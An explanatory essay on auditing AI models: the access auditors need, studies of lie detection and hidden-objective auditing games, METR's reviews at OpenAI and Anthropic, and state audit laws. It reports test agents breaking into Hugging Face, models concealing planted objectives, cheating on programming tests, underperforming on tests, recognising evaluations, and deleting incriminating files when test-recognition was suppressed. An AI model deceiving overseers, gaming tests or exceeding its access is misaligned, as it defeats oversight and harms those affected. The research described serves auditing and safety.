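*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the best-known case for giving outside auditors wider access to a model. An auditor who can only send queries finds failures only on inputs that somebody thought to try. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, examine parts of the model separately, or retrain a copy to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show. Training data and internal documents help the auditor decide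 where to look.

Companies that refuse outside auditors access to a model mostly cite trade secrecy and privacy. These concerns are real. Researchers have used even ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train imitations of it and get around its safeguards, and anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Casper and colleagues replied that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks small, for example by having auditors work on the company's premises. But a company with something to hide can cite the same concerns, and an outsider can't easily tell it from an honest one. A company can also shape the explanations it supplies, so auditors should trust them less than tests they have run themselves.

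### How much each kind of access is worth

The 2024 argument did not settle how much each level of access adds, or whether an auditor could make up for missing access with something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured both in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November 2026.

The researchers used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe was a small neural network that received whatever a given level of access provides and had to produce the audit's finding. They trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones. They repeated this for many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size, with probe size representing the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access provided only the model's output. Higher levels added its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest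 the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a different method might do better. The results were quite different across the three audit tasks.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of one group of applicants and 50 percent of another. The auditor doesn't know this, and submits 100 applications from each group. The standard error of the difference, which indicates how far the estimate will typically be from the truth, is:

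√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

Even if the auditor observes a gap of exactly 10 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the audit can't rule out that the model treats the groups equally. With 2,500 applications per group, the standard error falls to 0.014 and the interval narrows to between 7 and 13 points, which leaves little doubt that the model treats the groups differently. To have a four in five chance of detecting the gap, an auditor would need about 385 applications per group.

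The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups can be calculated from its outputs alone, and Goyal and colleagues found that looking inside the model adds little. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was the group. A probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

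New York City's Local Law 144 already requires independent bias audits of some hiring software. These audits compare how often a tool selects candidates of different sexes and races. Keeping the model's weights secret would do little harm to such an audit, as long as the auditor gets enough data.

The data also have to be realistic. If the auditor invents applicants who are identical except for their group, the result shows only whether the model uses the group directly. A model that relies on income will pass this test and still approve fewer people from a poorer group. An auditor can't tell what causes a gap from its size, and would next have to edit the applications to see which inputs produce it.

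### Catching a false answer

The lender in this example returned the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues also tested what happens when a company doesn't. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers and showed the probe one query at a time, along with a response. The probe had to determine whether that was the classifier's real response to the query or its response to a similar input with the opposite prediction.

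When the probe was given only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, or chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because "approve" looks the same whether or not it belongs to the application in question. Averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power, the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, especially when the probe had access to the hidden layers. Inner access therefore matters for this task, though the average AUROC with full access was only about 0.69.

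The setting may also understate what an auditor can do with outputs. The probe judged each response alone, from a classifier it had never seen. A human auditor could compare many answers from one model, or apply for loans as an ordinary customer and check whether the decisions match those the lender supplied for the audit. The experiment may also favor hidden layers, because the ones it used came from a genuine run of the model, whereas a company might fake them. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers would be harder than flipping an answer, but did not test this.

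### Detecting lies

The remaining task used four language models with public weights, from 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model's standing instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs:

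| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, an auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, so extra data did not fully make up for the lack of access. But the auditor needed very little access, because nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

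From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator who tested only Gemma could wrongly conclude that auditors of Mistral's model can manage without its hidden layers.

These scores hold only for the kind of lie in the training data. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds, such as when a model pretends not to know an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under similar pressure lied by picking a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model. Training on more transcripts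 usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, and more access had the same effect for some kinds.

This is probably because the probe had partly learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie. An auditor is more likely to worry about a model that lies without being told to, and would rarely have labelled examples of such lies. The 0.98 in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe would catch lies in a real audit.

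The three results support Casper and colleagues on false answers and, with reservations, on lies. For fairness gaps, they suggest that auditors should negotiate for data first. They can't settle the wider argument, because access in these tests went no further than reading activations. Nobody retrained a copy, changed an activation or read a document, and much of the 2024 argument depends on those uses of access. The first two tasks also used tiny networks with five inputs. In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for, unlike an auditor searching for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

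### An AI auditor that could only ask questions

A study of medical models published the same month shows more clearly how much a capable auditor can learn from queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death within six months, and four more to predict death or dependency. Each model used 25 facts about the patient.

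They then planted one defect in each of 24 copies and mixed these with the eight clean models. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. The shift was one unit of log-odds, which lowers a predicted risk of 20 percent to about 8 percent. Others treated an established risk factor as protective, or predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

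The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and make unlimited queries to the model, but it could not see the weights or the patient records, and was not told which models had defects. It audited every model three times, typically in about 16 minutes, and found the planted defect in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 defects.

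Astra also reported a great many other problems. A program checked each report against the model's average behaviour:

| Result of the check | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present in the model, but below the size limit | 412 |
| Failed: true for at least 5 percent of patients | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |
| Impossible to check | 43 |

Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failures described something real but small, typically a step that would raise a risk from 20 percent to between 22 and 23 percent. Only 15 percent of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't there.

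When Astra audited a model with a planted defect, it nearly always listed that defect first, which would save a human reader much of the sorting. But it also listed problems in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, and the first problem on those lists passed the check only six times. A hospital that received one of these lists could not tell from the list alone whether the top item was serious. Because every claim came from queries, the hospital could test it fairly easily by running more.

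Liu and Yang also audited the two clean neural networks with the weights available. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each network. The formula captured 95.1 percent of the variation in the network's log-odds with the weights and 94.7 percent without. Because both networks were clean, the comparison doesn't show whether weights would help to find defects. The formulas had a median of 128 terms across all the models, so a doctor could test one against the model but would not learn much by reading it.

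The conditions favoured the auditor. The models had only 25 inputs and returned exact scores, whereas a commercial product might return only "high risk" or "low risk". Liu and Yang's instructions to Astra named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study can't show how well Astra would find other kinds. The answers were also genuine. If a company returned false ones, Astra would accurately describe a model that the company doesn't use, and the tests with false answers suggest that Astra might not notice.

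### Six days at OpenAI

Outside reviews of the largest AI companies have so far been voluntary. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, has done much of the recent work. For a pilot review in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

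The terms were narrower after an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked on seven agreed questions. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover and could redact anything that was not already public. Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them.

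The researchers lacked the access they needed to test explanations. They could read the agents' actions and written reasoning but could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. If an agent's reasoning gave a motive for joining the attack, nobody could edit its prompt and rerun it to see whether that motive had mattered. This is a serious gap because written reasoning can omit the real cause of an answer, as Karvonen and colleagues' experiments show.

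OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To its credit, after they pointed out the limits of these, OpenAI shared a broader set of 1,196 on their last visit. The new set led them to expand and revise their report substantially. The researchers still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each new dataset.

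The researchers also depended on OpenAI for computing power. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. METR reports that Sol made errors the researchers did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

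METR accepted no payment beyond the credits. It acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its candour is reassuring, but an auditor that relies on companies to invite it back is less independent than one with a legal right of access.

The outside analysis still gave the public far more information than it would otherwise have had. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's own account, published the same day, at 37.

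### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. To estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

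Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material. The report also lists which important kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss.

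This is better than silent redaction, and Anthropic's reason is plausible. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion is especially valuable when evidence is that ambiguous, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one.

Internal documents gave METR information that was missing from the risk report Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"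 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between the two versions concerned what the company believed and told the public, so even full access to activations or weights would not have revealed it. Someone accountable for a model's safety may need evidence of what the company believed and said as much as an explanation of how the model works.

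### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the laws' common template, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The law firm Cooley (2026) observes that such laws have generally relied on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results, and that Illinois adds independent verification.

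| Law | In force | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual, from 2028 | 72 hours |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Neither law therefore creates an auditor who could demand to see a model's internals.

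The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

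The audit clause doesn't mention weights, activations, queries or computing power. Whether an auditor can get them depends on what is necessary to check that the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. If the developer has promised in its framework to monitor activations for signs of deception, an auditor could reasonably argue that checking this requires access to activations. If the developer has promised only to test outputs, the auditor has a much weaker case. A developer therefore has some control over how deep its own audit goes, through what it chooses to promise. No audit will take place before 2028, so nobody yet knows how auditors or courts will interpret the clause.

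The state might not see everything the auditor writes. The developer sends it a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. In the published version, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows, much as METR did for Anthropic's redactions.

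Federal law may eventually go further. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft as part of a discussion of independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, also proposes them. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits were at least as strict.

Requiring companies to report incidents could also prompt an outside review, because officials would learn that something had gone wrong. But Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Illinois definition is similar. It includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the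 deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that break out of a hacking test meet these conditions. If they don't, officials in Illinois could learn of a similar break-in only if the company or its victim chose to announce it.

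## Searching a language model for behaviour nobody has seen yet

The auditors in those experiments knew what kind of problem they were looking for. Before a company releases a language model, an internal or external reviewer may also have to judge whether the model has harmful tendencies that no test has revealed.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 100,000. If a reviewer tests it on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that all of them are clean is:

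(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The reviewer will therefore miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. If the model then handles 10 million conversations a day, it will give dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

Similar arithmetic puts an upper limit on the failure rate when every test is clean. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 10,000 clean tests, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests.

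Even this limit holds only if the test conversations resemble those users will have, the reviewer recognises the fault, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The last condition is doubtful for recent models.

However, random testing is inefficient. Suppose all the dangerous advice comes in conversations about one rare medicine, which make up 1 conversation in 10,000, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but 30 tests on that medicine would have a roughly 96 percent chance of revealing the fault. Testers would first need to know which medicine to ask about. The main argument for looking inside a model is that its activations or weights might help testers decide what to test, or reveal a tendency whose trigger nobody has found.

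### A game with a concealed objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this argument with an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a second network that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about such mistakes, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited other mistakes that appeared only in the documents.

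Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but also prompt-based attacks and searches of the training data.

This suggests that access mattered, although one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. The other three teams could also read the invented documents in the training data, so the game doesn't show how much interpretation helped them. In a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

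Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because they need auditors with free time, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary replies. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

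The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The weaker form of this training used only examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger form also penalised replies that did. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of concealment training, the researchers produced 56 models.

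The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could chat with the model in all 13 settings and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It made 16 runs on each model in each setting, or 896 runs per setting.

Three of the tools use unusual kinds of prompt. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a batch version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

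| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that stages conversations to provoke misconduct | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

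The three best tools needed no access to activations or weights. But text completion probably did so well partly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviours. A model trained on 40,000 documents about itself tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. The batch version succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. All four groups are the same size, so its average on the models trained with conversations works out at only about 31 percent.

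The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from partway through the network into the words they would predict. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34 percent with or without the tools. After the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

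The tools differed in the prompts they used as well as in whether they examined outputs or activations. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens always used the same 50 general prompts, whereas the batch tools could write new prompts to follow up a hint from the agent. White-box tools might do better if the agent could use them on a reply it already found suspicious.

### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

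In some runs, a white-box tool clearly helped. One document-trained model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but also in 15 with each of two batch tools, so it did not need the activations to find this behaviour.

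In other runs, a tool produced good evidence but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of the several causes they found is that the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use text completion one prompt at a time, it never did. The batch versions helped largely because they generated varied prompts that the agent would not have written itself.

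Tools also distracted the agent from questions that would have revealed the behaviour. With Petri's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and half of the runs with reports tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation. The agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the reports and in 60 of 64 without them. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's results more, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

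The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results and nothing else. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It had the same trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's reports described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

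A clue is therefore less useful than it appears in hindsight. Someone who already knows a model cheats on programming tests can easily see why a feature about programming formats is relevant, but an auditor sees it among hundreds of others. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent would probably miss less. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

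### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but it may also leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens and examined 33 models with planted behaviours. Using the lens on the first five tokens of unrelated web pages often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it produced words such as "culinary". Compared with agents that could only prompt the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

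Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single topic. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, but a later and larger comparison, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), found that this did not work reliably. The researchers planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to find with an activation oracle in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four.

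The training method made a large difference. With the usual ways of planting a behaviour, an investigator who read the oracle's answers identified it 41.1 percent of the time on average. The average fell to 10.8 percent when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the behaviour into the data for a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural tendency might arise, and to 16.3 percent when a second model learned the behaviour by imitating the first one's replies. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were trivial. But these figures suggest that the usual ways of planting behaviours can make interpretation tools look much better than they are.

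Planting a behaviour can also make tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. They re-examined 80 published models that used a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and found that the models' conversation score had fallen to about 86 percent of the original model's. After retraining by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a behaviour may be hard to detect because the model is damaged, rather than because the behaviour is being concealed.

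Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answered medical questions, which is closer to a fault that a hospital might encounter. Some models recommended lower doses for Asian patients, and others recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients. An agent audited 163 such models. All three white-box tools tested helped it find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias, by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without these tools, the agent tended to do better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools are most valuable when a model doesn't mention its bias, but whether they helped varied from one bias to another.

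It is hard to predict from these studies how well an auditor would do with a natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools brought no benefit on natural behaviours, which is a reason to expect less than AuditBench's results suggest. But their agents already knew which behaviour to explain, whereas a reviewer before release has to discover it. Neither benchmark measures how well anyone can discover an unknown natural behaviour, and it is hard to see how one could, since the researchers would need to know the answer.

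### Training a copy to test a suspicion

A method from November 2026 comes closer, because its inventors tried it on natural behaviours that an expensive search of prompts had already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change. Their idea is that a model that already has the tendency needs less change to display it openly. They measure this by comparing two training runs:

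recovered share = score after training a fraction p of the weights / score after training all of them

The score is a judge model's rating of how strongly the replies show the behaviour. Letting too few weights change is useless because no model learns anything, and so is letting all of them change, because every model then learns the behaviour.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Kane and colleagues did not see this behaviour with their ordinary test prompts, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered it. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 percent of the trainable weights change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which tends to express distress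 in long conversations, likewise needed changes to fewer weights to learn distressed replies than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

This method is promising because the reviewer doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviour. In a separate test, limited training distinguished models with planted behaviours from clean ones, while ten kinds of prompt attack failed to do so. But the reviewer still has to think of the behaviour and write examples of it. A behaviour might also be easy to learn because it is close to a chatbot's usual replies. Claiming to have run some code is a smaller departure from those replies than recommending hard drugs, so the comparison may partly measure how unusual each behaviour is. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires permission to train a copy of the model,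 which outside auditors rarely get.

### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic has used interpretation in its own release reviews and has published results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believed to be the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. The audit concentrated on whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and whether it behaved well for that reason. If so, good test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

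As training went on, the model's outputs more often included remarks that a scenario looked like a test. To see whether its activations showed the same change, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a version from partway through training, then compared that version's features with those of the final model. Features for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among those that had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct.

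The reviewers also exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and this method changes the scores as follows:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 1 doubles the difference between the new model and the old one, so a rare new behaviour may become common enough to notice. In the amplified model's replies, statements that it was being tested appeared more often and earlier. This method needs the scores of both models but not their activations.

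In the most informative experiment, Anthropic chose 14 activation patterns that seemed related to recognising a test and subtracted them one at a time from the model's activations as it worked through the scenarios. The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned a test | Misconduct, normal model | Misconduct with a pattern subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
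| Temptations to protect its own position | Over 80% | 0 of 100 | Up to 8% or 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 of 50 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

By the 3/n rule, no misconduct in 100 scenarios would put the rate on similar scenarios below about 3 percent. The rule assumes that the model responds to a test as it would to a real situation. Subtracting one of the patterns raised the misconduct rate to 8 or 9 percent. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it, but it deleted them when a pattern was subtracted. Its normal reply did not mention a test, so a reviewer could not have learned from it that recognising a test might have played a part in the refusal.

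The 8 or 9 percent comes from the most damaging patterns, and most of the others produced between 0 and 5 percent. It is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Changing a model's activations can also impair its reasoning, and Anthropic adjusted the strength of the changes by trial and error. As a check, it subtracted ten random features of the same size, which caused no misconduct. This makes general impairment a less likely explanation, but some patterns may still have combined recognising tests with something else, such as ethical caution. Without intervention, the features were only weakly related to whether an earlier version of the model misbehaved.

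Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's good behaviour. Even with the most damaging pattern subtracted, the model misbehaved less often on the first set of scenarios than the older Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11 percent. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more salient.

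This is perhaps the hardest use of interpretation covered here to replace with output tests. Anthropic recommends making the scenarios more realistic, but a reviewer who did so could not be sure from the replies alone that the model no longer recognised them as tests. The experiment cannot settle this either, because nobody knows the right answer.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model. Anthropic gave two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests, or it might recognise misuse partly by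 asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also ask this in real conditions. The two explanations have very different implications for a release, and thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which is right.

The problem persists in newer models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, notes that the model doesn't always mention it when it recognises a test. It also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated that it represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If that interpretation is right, teaching the model that such actions are wrong would not be enough to stop them.

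Outsiders can read system cards but can rarely repeat the experiments in them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the card thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that it underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It also objects that most of the AI systems that evaluated the model came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.
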